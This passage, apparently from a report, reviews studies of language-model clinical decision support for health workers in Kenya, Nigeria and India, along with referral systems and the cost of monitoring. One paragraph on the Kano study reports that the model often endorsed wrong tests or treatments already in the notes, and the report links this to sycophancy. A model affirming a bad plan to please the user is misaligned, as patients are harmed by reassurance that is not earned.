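The Kano study measured distance from a physician's plan, not harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to look for harmful advice in 1,469 records from Penda Health's 16 clinics in Kenya. Between July and September 2024, clinical officers there had used the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when they clicked a button. Each record shows the officer's notes before the advice, the advice, and the officer's final notes.

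The reviewers found that 99% of the responses fitted local guidelines and only 3.4% contained made-up or inaccurate content. Some of those mistakes came from missing local context. The model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

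In 115 records (7.8%), the reviewers found a recommendation that could harm the patient, most often an inappropriate medicine. They rated 37 of these as major concerns. Clinical officers adopted the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so 67 of the 115 (58%) reached the final notes in some form.

However, 547 records contained a safety concern before the model gave any advice. The advice led clinical officers to remove the risk in 67 of these cases and reduce it in another 51, which together make up 22% of the records that began with a concern. The study's abstract describes all 118 cases as fully mitigated, but the detailed results do not. In 362 other cases, the clinical officer kept a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful guidance.

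The amount of work that advice required may explain much of why clinical officers seemed more willing to follow bad advice than good. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns again, they found that many were judgement calls. In most, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the notes, so a clinical officer could "adopt" the harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas she had to change her plan to benefit from good advice. A reassuring comment on a bad plan can therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, which is one reason sycophancy matters here too.

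The review had no comparison group, and one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. But Penda's urban clinics had laboratories, regular training and a good supply of medicines, and a community health worker working alone would have fewer chances to discover a mistake before it hurt someone.

### AI Consult's coloured alerts

Clinical officers used the first version of AI Consult in only about half of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version that runs without a request, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe in detail. Whenever the clinical officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour:

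- **Green** appears as a tick and means the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red** opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her plan.

Penda had to fix several problems that would also affect a CHW assistant. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. In another design, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of unfinished notes, which produced more red alerts. Penda added the green tick later, because without it clinical officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Missing details in the patient's history had also triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed those rules but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

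To test this version, Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. For the other half, AI Consult ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits with 106 clinical officers. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinical officers had seen alerts.

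In the first month, the alerts made little difference to the number of plans that ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda's managers had reviewed the alerts and thought most were good, so they began to promote the tool. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinical officers every week and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers also tracked each person's "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on any part of the notes was still red, and told clinical officers how they compared with their peers.

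| | First month | After promotion began |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in history-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Fewer errors in ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Fewer errors in diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Fewer errors in treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

Among clinical officers who saw the alerts, the left-in-red rate fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among those who did not. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so the clinical officers may have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

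Promotion probably helped, but the study can't show how much. During the first month, Penda also made the alerts faster and more reliable, and by the end they arrived in under three seconds on average. The clinical officers had also had more practice by then.

The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. The physician panel, like the academic reviewers in Kano, saw only the notes, and the alerts encouraged clinical officers to write longer ones. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that unusually high error rates at the start and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the gains. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. There was no clear difference in how many patients said they felt better.

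The alerts also lengthened the median visit, from 13.0 minutes without them to 16.4 with them. That would be a heavy burden for an ASHA with several more homes to visit.

### What the colours can and cannot convey

The colours did carry some information. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Notes with a diagnosis error | Notes with a treatment error | Notes with an error in ordering tests |
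|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Diagnosis and treatment errors were much more common after a red result than after a green one, but errors involving tests were almost equally common after either colour. Tests were also where the CHEWs in Kano failed to tell good advice from bad.

The green tick is the most worrying part of the design, because the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where treatment ended in green. A CHW who sees a green tick may stop looking for problems. A neutral message such as "No comment. Follow the chart" would show her that the check had finished without implying that her plan was right.

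In the later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so they usually deserve attention. But requiring a worker to acknowledge an alert works only if the alert appears. During the first month of Penda's study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software wasn't yet showing alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinical officer saw them.

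The fixed algorithm's danger signs should trigger the red alerts a CHW sees. The model's warnings can appear in yellow, except when it suggests an urgent referral that the rules don't cover. This also limits how often the model can interrupt her.

Managers should be careful about setting targets based on the alert colours. A falling left-in-red rate could mean that workers are correcting their plans, or that they are accepting wrong alerts or rewording their notes until the colour changes. One of Penda's clinical officers complained that AI Consult kept flagging injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. If her ranking depends on clearing the alert, she has a reason to prescribe tablets that the patient can't keep down. It would be fairer to count a red alert as resolved when the worker gives a good reason for overriding it, and to have a supervisor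 check a sample of those reasons.

### Asking for the worker's plan first

People who commit to an answer before seeing a machine's advice tend to rely on the advice less, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews. A health worker who commits first can compare the advice with her own answer. But several experiments show that committing first doesn't by itself protect her from bad advice.

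In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy then rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

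The balance was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. The CHEWs in Kano also wrote their plans before seeing the AI's advice, and they still did poorly at separating good advice from bad.

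It may not matter much whether the model or the clinician gives an opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial measured general diagnostic performance, so it could have missed a difference in how physicians handled wrong advice.

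Asking for the worker's plan first is still worthwhile if it takes only a few seconds. Instead of writing a full note, a CHW could enter the boy's signs and then tap "malaria medicine", "amoxicillin", "both", "advice only" or "refer" before the screen shows any advice. The app should hide her choice from the model, so that its advice isn't skewed towards her plan, and record when the advice changes her mind. If the boy has a danger sign, the app should skip this step and immediately show the instruction to refer him urgently.

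### Making fewer recommendations

The model in Kano recommended nearly four changes per patient, even though it was instructed to give concise, high-priority advice. Of the CHEWs who answered the exit survey, 44% found the feedback too long. No study has randomly assigned health workers to receive fewer recommendations, so the evidence for limiting their number comes from how health workers acted on the ones they received.

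If the model in Kano had made no recommendations about laboratory tests, and the CHEWs had treated the rest of its advice as they did in the study, they would have made about 56 changes towards the physician's plan and 23 away from it per 100 patients. That is a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 in the study. The CHEWs would have lost some useful suggestions, such as the advice to skip malaria tests that would have been negative, but the fixed rules can determine who needs a malaria test.

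A programme can remove whole types of advice that its workers can't judge or that the model often gets wrong. This is safer than limiting the model to two comments, because the most important comment might be the third. If the programme sets a limit, it should check on local test cases that the model puts the most dangerous problem first.

The history and examination suggestions should get more space, because most of them were helpful but the CHEWs followed fewer than a quarter. An assistant could ask one question at a time, such as "Can he drink?", and wait for the answer before giving any advice.

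### Giving reasons the worker can check

Giving reasons for the advice often makes it more convincing to health workers whether it is right or wrong, so reasons may not help them spot mistakes.

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the model's sources supported its answer. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model and in 23 of 25 if none did. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, and questions with persuasive sources may have been harder in other ways. Even so, a link to a guideline doesn't guarantee that a reader will catch a wrong answer.

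*AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

Studies of ASHAs give more reason for concern. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reports that Okolo and colleagues, in a study that predates today's language models, found that ASHAs knew little about AI and often assumed it could not be wrong. In a later study, many ASHAs misread simple visual explanations of diagnostic predictions. In the ASHABot pilot, Ramjee and colleagues found that ASHAs treated the chatbot as an authority and were not sceptical of its answers.

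*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested how ASHAs responded to advice in different styles. The ASHAs preferred stories to plain information, but in ambiguous situations the stories led them to rely on the advice uncritically. A programme that chose its wording by asking ASHAs what they liked would therefore have picked the riskier style.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A community health worker can't easily check a page of guidelines in English or the model's confidence percentage, but she can check a reason that refers to something in front of her, such as "You counted 46 breaths. For his age, 40 or more is fast." If she had counted 36, she would see the mistake at once, and if she wasn't sure, she could count again.

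For anything the fixed rules don't cover, the assistant should name the sign its advice depends on and say what would change the advice. For example, "Refer him today if he really did swallow kerosene. Ask his mother what was in the bottle" lets the CHW check whether the advice fits this child, which "Kerosene poisoning can cause severe lung damage" doesn't, though it is true. No trial has yet tested this kind of wording with CHWs.

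### Warning workers and letting them practise

Telling workers that the assistant can be wrong is necessary but achieves little by itself. The CHEWs in Kano had heard this warning, and 17 of the 19 who answered the exit survey still said they trusted the model's advice.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate the model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

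That average includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the whole drop came from the other three, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each, even though nobody had to use the advice. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger drop.

Experience offers some protection against bad advice, but CHWs have less experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions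 correct to build the readers' trust. Many training sessions for health workers build trust in the same way by accident, because the trainer demonstrates the assistant on questions it answers well.

A better session would include wrong advice from the start. The CHWs could work through written or acted cases, knowing that some of the advice is wrong but not which. The trainer would then go over every mistake, so that nobody leaves believing a dangerous answer. No trial has shown that this improves CHWs' judgement, but it would let the programme measure, before any patient is at risk, whether they can reject bad advice.

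For example, 30 CHWs could each work through ten cases, three of them with wrong advice, giving 90 chances to reject a mistake. The team would count how often the workers followed the right advice and how often they followed the wrong advice, as in the Kano table. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the workers would be filtering well. If they were 80% and 75%, the programme would be relying on workers who reject only a quarter of the wrong advice. With 90 decisions, the wrong-advice figure is accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way, and it is less accurate if a few workers account for most of the mistakes.

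The same exercise can compare two versions of the screen. Half of the CHWs could see the model's reasons and half only its instructions, or half could enter their own plan before seeing the advice. The team should choose the version that leads to fewer dangerous decisions, even if the workers prefer the other one. If workers still follow most of the wrong advice on a topic, the assistant shouldn't give treatment advice on it unless a qualified person reads the answer first.

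## Arranging referral and human answers for cases beyond the assistant

When a case is beyond both the assistant and the CHW, the CHW needs a qualified person to answer her questions, a clinic to treat the patient, or both. These are harder to provide than the software, and several well-run projects have struggled with them.

### Five links between a sick child and treatment

Suppose it is nine in the evening and the two-year-old boy with a fever has become hard to wake. If the CHW asks for help, five things have to go right before he gets treatment:

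1. She or the assistant recognises that the case is beyond them.
2. Her call or message reaches a person.
3. That person answers in time.
4. The family travels to a facility.
5. The facility is open and has the staff and drugs to treat him.

Suppose each of the five links works for 80% of the cases that reach it. Only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵) would then get through all five, and the other two-thirds of patients would go untreated.

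Fixing only one step doesn't help much. If recognition became perfect and nothing else changed, 41% of cases would make it through every step. To raise that to 80%, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

Removing steps is more effective. If the boy goes to the clinic because of a danger sign, without needing anyone's approval, his treatment no longer depends on reaching a person or getting an answer, and the share rises to 51%. Human advice is then for cases that can safely wait for it, or for help on the way to the clinic.

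The 80% is only an illustration. Where projects have measured real links, some did far worse.

### How ASHABot passed questions to ANMs

The ASHABot chatbot searches doctor-approved documents and uses GPT-4 to write an answer from what it finds. If the documents don't contain an answer, it replies "I don't know" to the ASHA and forwards her question to ANMs.

An earlier version of the software, built for a hospital, sent each answer to one doctor for checking. ANMs have 18 months of training, so Ramjee and colleagues decided not to rely on any one of them. ASHABot first asks an ANM whether she will take a question. If she agrees, she sees the text, and the recording if the ASHA spoke, and can type or record a reply. The software needs at least three relevant replies and sends the ASHA the majority answer without naming anyone. If it has too few replies or a tie, it asks more ANMs. Doctors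 on the research team approve additions to the document collection so ASHABot can answer the same question next time.

The 2024 trial in Rajasthan ran for 107 days with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
| Questions forwarded to ANMs | 264 (16%) |
| Prompts sent to ANMs | 6,915 |
| Prompts that ANMs accepted | 1,491 (22%) |
| Messages that ANMs sent in reply | 788 |
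| Average replies per question | 2.3 |
| Questions that reached a consensus answer | 19 (7%) |
| Mean time for an ANM to reply | 31 hours |
| Mean time to a consensus answer | 59 hours |

By the time a consensus answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere, and she often overlooked the consensus answer. Wait times varied so widely that a few very late replies probably raised the averages, so the typical wait may have been shorter.

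Requiring three replies was part of the problem, because questions got only 2.3 replies on average. But dropping that rule wouldn't have made ASHABot fast enough for emergencies, since a single reply took 31 hours on average. ANMs also sent no replies after 5pm, so nobody would have answered a question about the boy until the next day.

The ANMs had several reasons for not replying. ASHABot sent each of them about four prompts a day on top of their normal work, and most saw nothing to gain, in money or otherwise, from answering. Some found the questions too basic, and one complained of "silly questions" from ASHAs with years of experience. Some also feared blame for a wrong answer or for admitting that they didn't know.

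ANMs could not answer other questions as written. One asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, which depends on whether her pregnancy is high-risk, but ASHABot gave the ANM no way to ask. ANMs were also reluctant to play recordings in public. They got no feedback on their replies, only the same thank-you message from ASHABot whether they were right, wrong or had written "I do not know".

A few ANMs were keen. One sent 244 of the 788 messages and asked a hospital doctor about eye donation so she could answer a question. But three sent none, and a service that relies on one ANM will stop when she goes on leave.

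When no answer came, ASHAs relied on other sources or what they already knew. One asked a more senior health worker about a baby who had swallowed too much iron syrup, who said an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent her patients to the two she already knew. For questions they considered critical, ASHAs turned to handbooks, the internet, ANMs or doctors. The lack of a reply was therefore mostly a nuisance for them, but it would be more dangerous for a CHW who waited for one.

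Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting how many questions each supervisor gets in a day, considering payment and other incentives, and letting the worker rephrase an unclear question before anyone else sees it. These changes would help with routine questions, but urgent ones need someone on duty to answer them.

### PROMPTS and its paid nurses

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan maternal health organisation, has 18 nurses covering its text-message service, PROMPTS, around the clock. PROMPTS is for pregnant women and new mothers rather than CHWs, and it works on any basic phone. It receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent. These skip the AI and go into a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her.

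If the 7% applies to all 15,000 questions, the nurses receive about 1,050 flagged messages a day. That is 58 each even if every nurse works every day, and they also audit the AI's other answers. The ANMs in Rajasthan had far fewer questions and left most of them unanswered. The obvious difference is that Jacaranda employs its nurses to do this work, though the two services differ in other ways too.

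NPR doesn't report how quickly the nurses respond or how many of the women they call reach a clinic. Its evidence of benefit is a few stories from Lisa Mushega, a policy expert at a coalition that includes Jacaranda. In one, a worried mother learned that her newborn needed to go to a health facility, and the baby turned out to have jaundice. PROMPTS shows that a staffed queue can operate at this scale, but it hasn't yet been shown to save lives.

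Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked NPR what happens when the software treats an urgent message as routine. At this volume, if 5% of messages were urgent and the software caught 95% of those, about 38 urgent messages a day would still go to the AI. A CHW can reduce this risk because she is with the patient and can press an emergency button without relying on software to interpret her words.

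### How a model can pass on uncertain cases

Engineers call it deferral when a model passes a case to a person instead of answering. A programme can combine several ways of deciding which cases to pass on.

- **Fixed triggers** send certain topics to a person every time, such as any question about a newborn's medicine. They are easy to inspect, but they can't anticipate every dangerous case.
- **Missing guidance** was ASHABot's trigger. It reduces invention, but the model can still answer wrongly from the wrong passage or defer an easy question that the speech software has garbled.
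- **Confidence scores** come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from asking it how sure it is. A model can be confidently wrong, so the team has to check on local questions how often answers with a given score are correct.
- **Repeated answers** reveal some guesses. The software asks the same question several times, perhaps in different words, and defers if the answers recommend different actions. It will miss a mistake that the model makes every time, and each extra answer adds cost and delay.
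- **A trained router** is a separate model that learns which questions the assistant tends to get wrong and the staff tend to get right. It needs many graded answers from both, which few CHW programmes have.

Each method except the fixed triggers needs a cut-off. A cautious one sends more questions to people, and it is tempting to treat that as the safe choice. But deferral only helps if somebody answers. Let *q* be the chance that a person replies in time. Deferring is safer than letting the model answer when:

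risk from the model's answer > *q* × risk from the person's answer + (1 − *q*) × risk if nobody replies

Suppose that, for one uncertain question, the model has a 10% chance of giving dangerous advice and a nurse has a 2% chance. If nobody replies, the CHW guesses, and her guess is dangerous 20% of the time. These risks are invented, but the reply rates in the first two rows show how much staffing matters:

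| | Chance of a timely reply | Risk after deferring |
|---|---|---|
| ASHABot's consensus rate, CHW guesses | 7% | 18.7% |
| Well-staffed line, CHW guesses | 90% | 3.8% |
| ASHABot's consensus rate, CHW follows a safe default (5% risk) | 7% | 4.8% |

Compared with the model's 10% risk, deferring the question would nearly double the risk at ASHABot's reply rate and cut it by more than half with a well-staffed line. The last row shows that a good default action can protect the patient almost as well as a nurse, even when hardly anyone replies. The default might be to send the patient to a clinic, but the family has to spend money and time on the visit, so a programme can't use it for every doubtful question.

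The cut-off for deferring questions to staff should depend on how many they can handle, and it may have to change at night. When a programme tests deferral, it should count both the dangerous answers the model failed to defer and the safe ones it deferred unnecessarily.

### Rectal artesunate and the CARAMAL project

Simpler tools than language models have failed at the last two steps, travel and treatment. One is rectal artesunate, a malaria drug that a CHW can give as a suppository to a young child who may be too ill to swallow. It kills parasites quickly, but one dose doesn't cure severe malaria. The child still has to reach a hospital for artesunate injections, followed by three days of tablets.

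Rectal artesunate reduced deaths among children under six by about 25% in a large randomised trial in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania, according to WHO's *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2022). The trial ensured that participants got referral and good care. Deaths doubled among older children and adults, and WHO recommends the drug only for children under six.

The CARAMAL project then studied what happened when health authorities in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda introduced the drug through their ordinary services. CHWs gave it in all three countries, and staff at small health centres also gave it in Congo and Nigeria. The Nigerian CHWs were Community Oriented Resource Persons, who follow the iCCM rules, rather than CHEWs, as described in *Treatment-Seeking for Children with Suspected Severe Malaria*. Researchers followed up 6,286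 children under five who had a positive malaria test, fever and at least one danger sign.

| | Congo | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who received the drug once it was available | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Died within 28 days, before the drug's introduction | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Died within 28 days, after its introduction | 6.7% | 16.1% | 0.7% |
| Given the tablets after injections at the referral facility | 68% | 0% | 71% |

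The drug did not visibly improve survival. Between 35% and 49% of the referred children never reached the facility. WHO reported that fewer than 10% of the children in the study received both the injections and the full course of tablets.

Children who received the suppository were less likely to complete referral, according to WHO. Perhaps they improved after the first dose and their parents saw less reason to pay for a long journey. Reassuring advice from an assistant could have the same effect.

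### Whether CARAMAL could show harm

Watson, Peto and White (2023) argue in *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate* that the project could not show that the drug caused harm or that it failed to help. The children were not randomly assigned to groups, and the groups differed in ways that could explain the deaths.

In Nigeria, more than two-thirds of the children enrolled before the drug was introduced came through CHWs. Afterwards, more than half came through health centres, which saw sicker children. Deaths rose most steeply between February and May 2020, when COVID-19 was disrupting care. The project also encouraged families to seek help, so the figures may include some children who would previously have died at home uncounted.

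Comparing children who did and didn't get the drug is no more reliable. In Nigeria, 19.7% of those who received it died, compared with 7.7% of those who didn't. Watson and colleagues think that health workers with limited supplies gave it to the sickest children. Much of the difference appeared within 48 hours, which is hard to explain if the drug was the cause, because it clears parasites rapidly. Some records may also be wrong, because health workers whose patients had died had a reason to say they gave the drug.

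They also found a statistical mistake. In Congo, the odds of death appeared three times as high with the drug after the researchers adjusted for referral and hospital treatment. But a child who dies on the way can't complete referral, so this adjustment distorts the comparison. Without any adjustment, the odds were only 1.25 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These objections are strong enough to rule out CARAMAL as evidence that the drug kills children. They weaken its findings on incomplete referral and treatment much less, and Watson and colleagues themselves call the study valuable on that point. The original trial also has limits. Its result wasn't statistically significant across all the patients it randomised, and the large benefit for children who took more than six hours to reach hospital came from an analysis that wasn't planned in advance.

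The project's own researchers also believe the drug can save lives. In *Pre-referral rectal artesunate* (2022), they attribute the missing benefit mainly to gaps in care after the first dose. The two sides disagree about whether to hold back the drug until those gaps are closed.

In January 2022, WHO told countries that hadn't introduced rectal artesunate to wait, and encouraged the others not to expand its use. Sales of the drug more than halved, partly because of this advice, according to *Severe malaria intervention status in Nigeria*. A commentary, *WHO should accelerate, not stall, rectal artesunate deployment*, said children were dying because of the pause. White, Peto and Watson (2024), in *Rectal artesunate*, put the death rate from severe malaria at close to 100% without treatment and less than 10% with it.

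WHO asked independent experts to review the evidence and issued new advice in July 2023 (WHO, *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment*, 2023). The review found that biases in CARAMAL's design made its results on deaths and referral hard to interpret (Olumese, *WHO Update on Rectal Artesunate for Pre-referral Treatment in Children*, 2023). WHO dropped its earlier advice to wait and told countries using or considering the drug to strengthen every step, from the CHW's training and supplies to transport and hospital treatment.

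The argument for releasing artesunate before the referral system is ready doesn't apply to an assistant's referral advice. The drug acts on the parasites even if the child never reaches a hospital, whereas advice to refer him urgently doesn't help if he stays at home.

### The Zambian programme

A programme in Zambia tried to improve every step between the community and the health centre at once. Between 2018 and 2021, it trained unpaid community health volunteers in ten rural districts to give children rectal artesunate and refer them. It also retrained 726 clinical officers and nurses to treat severe malaria and helped get injectable artesunate to rural health centres, so that families didn't have to travel as far. Communities set up food banks and emergency savings, and some had bicycle ambulances with covered trailers.

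In the first two districts, recorded deaths fell from 22 of 699 children with severe malaria (3.1%) to 2 of 365 (0.5%). In the other eight, they fell from 14 of 225 (6.2%) to 2 of 321 (0.6%).

These are large falls, but the programme had no comparison districts, so there is no way to tell how much of the change it caused. The death rates come from health facilities and leave out children who died at home or on the way to a facility. The last figures come from a survey of only 40 of the 217 facilities.

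In the pilot before this programme, confirmed severe cases rose from 190 to 619 between one malaria season and the next, while deaths in the same months fell from 14 to 3. Better detection can lower the death rate by adding milder cases, but that wouldn't reduce the number of deaths. Something probably did improve, though the weather, bed nets or insecticide spraying could have contributed.

It is also unclear from the results which part of the programme mattered most. In the first two districts, 34% of the children who received the drug travelled by bicycle ambulance, compared with 5% in the other eight, yet both groups of districts ended with similar death rates. The drugs in the health centres may have mattered more than the bicycles, or the bicycles may have gone to the places that needed them most. Drug stocks did improve in the eight districts, where the share of surveyed facilities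 with all four main malaria drugs rose from 5% to 79%.

### An app for pre-eclampsia that did not improve outcomes

The CLIP trials provide stronger evidence because they randomly assigned whole areas. They are also closer to how assistants are used today because CHWs followed instructions from an app. The trials aimed to reduce harm from pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. *The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues, 2020) combined the results from India, Pakistan and Mozambique, covering 69,330 pregnancies in 44 areas.

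In half the areas, CHWs visited pregnant women at home, measured their blood pressure and tested their urine for protein. The app estimated the risk and showed the CHW whether to give a blood pressure tablet, inject magnesium sulphate to prevent convulsions, or refer the woman to a hospital. In India, the workers were ASHAs and ANMs, according to *Economic and cost-effectiveness analysis of the Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) trials*.

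The community health workers carried out the visits as planned and caused no serious harm. But 24% of pregnancies in their areas ended in death or serious illness for the mother or baby, compared with 22% elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment, the results make it unlikely that the programme reduced the odds of a bad outcome by more than about 10%.

The referral path had gaps at several points. CHWs reached only 58% of the women in their areas, and just over half of those got a visit every four weeks. The app led to 1,255 referrals, and 864 women accepted. The researchers report this as 82%, but 864 is 69% of 1,255, so their figure probably leaves out about 200 women whose decision was unknown. Women who accepted a referral may not have reached the hospital, and the researchers couldn't follow what happened to those who did. Apart from a few training events,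 the project did little to improve the hospitals.

Referral may still have helped some women. Only 6% of those visited needed it, so an average across all pregnancies could hide a benefit to them. Women who had at least eight visits did better, and von Dadelszen and colleagues recommend having enough CHWs to provide that many. However, a woman who gives birth early or dies has less time to receive eight visits, so the visits may not have caused the better outcomes.

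CLIP's app was a fixed algorithm, and CHWs used it competently. Replacing it with a language model would have left the hospitals and the shortage of workers unchanged.

### What to build before launch

Emergencies need a route that bypasses the model. The danger-sign checklist on the first screen should have a large button that works without typing or speech. Pressing it should alert a person and show the treatment to give before leaving and the nearest suitable facility that is open. The family should be able to leave without waiting for a reply. If the CHW types or says a danger sign in an ordinary question, the software should show the same screen.

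The phone line needs a qualified person on duty who has pay and time set aside for the work and can ask the CHW questions. In an urgent case, one qualified person's answer within ten minutes is more useful than a consensus after two days. If the person on duty doesn't pick up within a set time limit, the call should go to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, the CHW should take the default action.

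The number of staff needed depends on when questions arrive as well as how many. Suppose 1,000 CHWs each ask one question a day and the assistant passes on 5%, or 50 questions. ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5am and 9am, so if these questions followed the same pattern, 18 or 19 would arrive in those four hours. If each takes about ten minutes, one nurse would be busy three-quarters of the time, and the average wait would be about 34 minutes, based on a standard queueing formula. With two nurses, it would be less than two minutes. If the assistant passed on 16% of questions, as ASHABot did, the line would need several more nurses.

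**A default for every kind of silence.** The ministry's clinicians should decide in advance what the CHW does if nobody answers or the network fails:

| Situation | Default action |
|---|---|
| The patient has a danger sign | Give the treatment on the chart and send the patient now |
| The chart covers the problem | Follow the chart |
| The chart doesn't cover it, but the patient seems stable | Give no new medicine, send the patient to the clinic the next day and explain which signs mean leaving sooner |
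| The question isn't about a sick patient | Wait for a reply by the next working day |

These instructions have to be stored on the phone or on paper so that CHWs can use them without a connection. They also need to cover families who can't travel. According to Olumese's summary of WHO guidance, a child with severe malaria who can't travel should continue the rectal treatment until able to swallow, then take a full course of tablets. This advice rests on thin evidence and expert opinion, but it at least gives a CHW without a vehicle something to follow.

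The programme should record when a referred patient left, when they arrived and whether they got the treatment. It shouldn't count a referral as an arrival just because it was advised or accepted. In Zambia, the health facility gave the family a form to take back to the volunteer, and 83% of the children who had received the drug came back with one. A missing form doesn't prove that a child never arrived, so somebody should phone the family or the clinic by the next morning.

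When a patient doesn't complete a referral, the reason matters. In CARAMAL, families often mentioned distance and cost, while other children didn't go because they had improved. In Congo, children who didn't complete referral were less likely to be dead or sick after 28 days than those who went promptly, probably because parents took the sickest children to hospital. A programme that compared the two groups without accounting for how sick the children were to begin with might conclude that referral was harmful.

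The team should rehearse the whole path before launch, including at night and on a Sunday. A CHW in a remote village can press the button for an imaginary patient while someone times the reply, looks for a driver and checks whether the clinic is open and has the drugs. A few dozen rehearsals will show which steps are weakest.

If transport is the main obstacle, the Zambian programme's costs are a guide. The programme reported a cost of $36,000 per district for 20 bicycle ambulances, spare parts and training for 60 riders. Where the roads suit them, bicycle ambulances may help a child like this boy more than any software the same money could buy.

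## Monitoring thousands of conversations with few reviewers

Once thousands of CHWs use an assistant, a programme's few available clinicians cannot read every conversation, so the programme has to choose which ones they check for bad answers.

### What checking every answer would cost

Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors $9.17 for each answer they rated. To estimate the cost of checking a national service, they assumed a reviewer at a tenth of that price and one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 CHWs. With 240 working days a year, the sum is:

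60,000 × 240 × $0.917 ≈ $13.2 million a year

Reviewing a year's worth of answers at the doctors' full rate would cost $132 million. The models' answers in Kinyarwanda cost an average of $0.0044 each, or about $63,000 for the year. Even with the cheap reviewer, reviewing an answer costs about 200 times as much as generating it.

Reviewing every answer would take too much clinician time as well as money. If each review took three minutes, 60,000 answers a day would occupy 375 clinicians for eight hours each, and Rwanda surely needs them more for other work.

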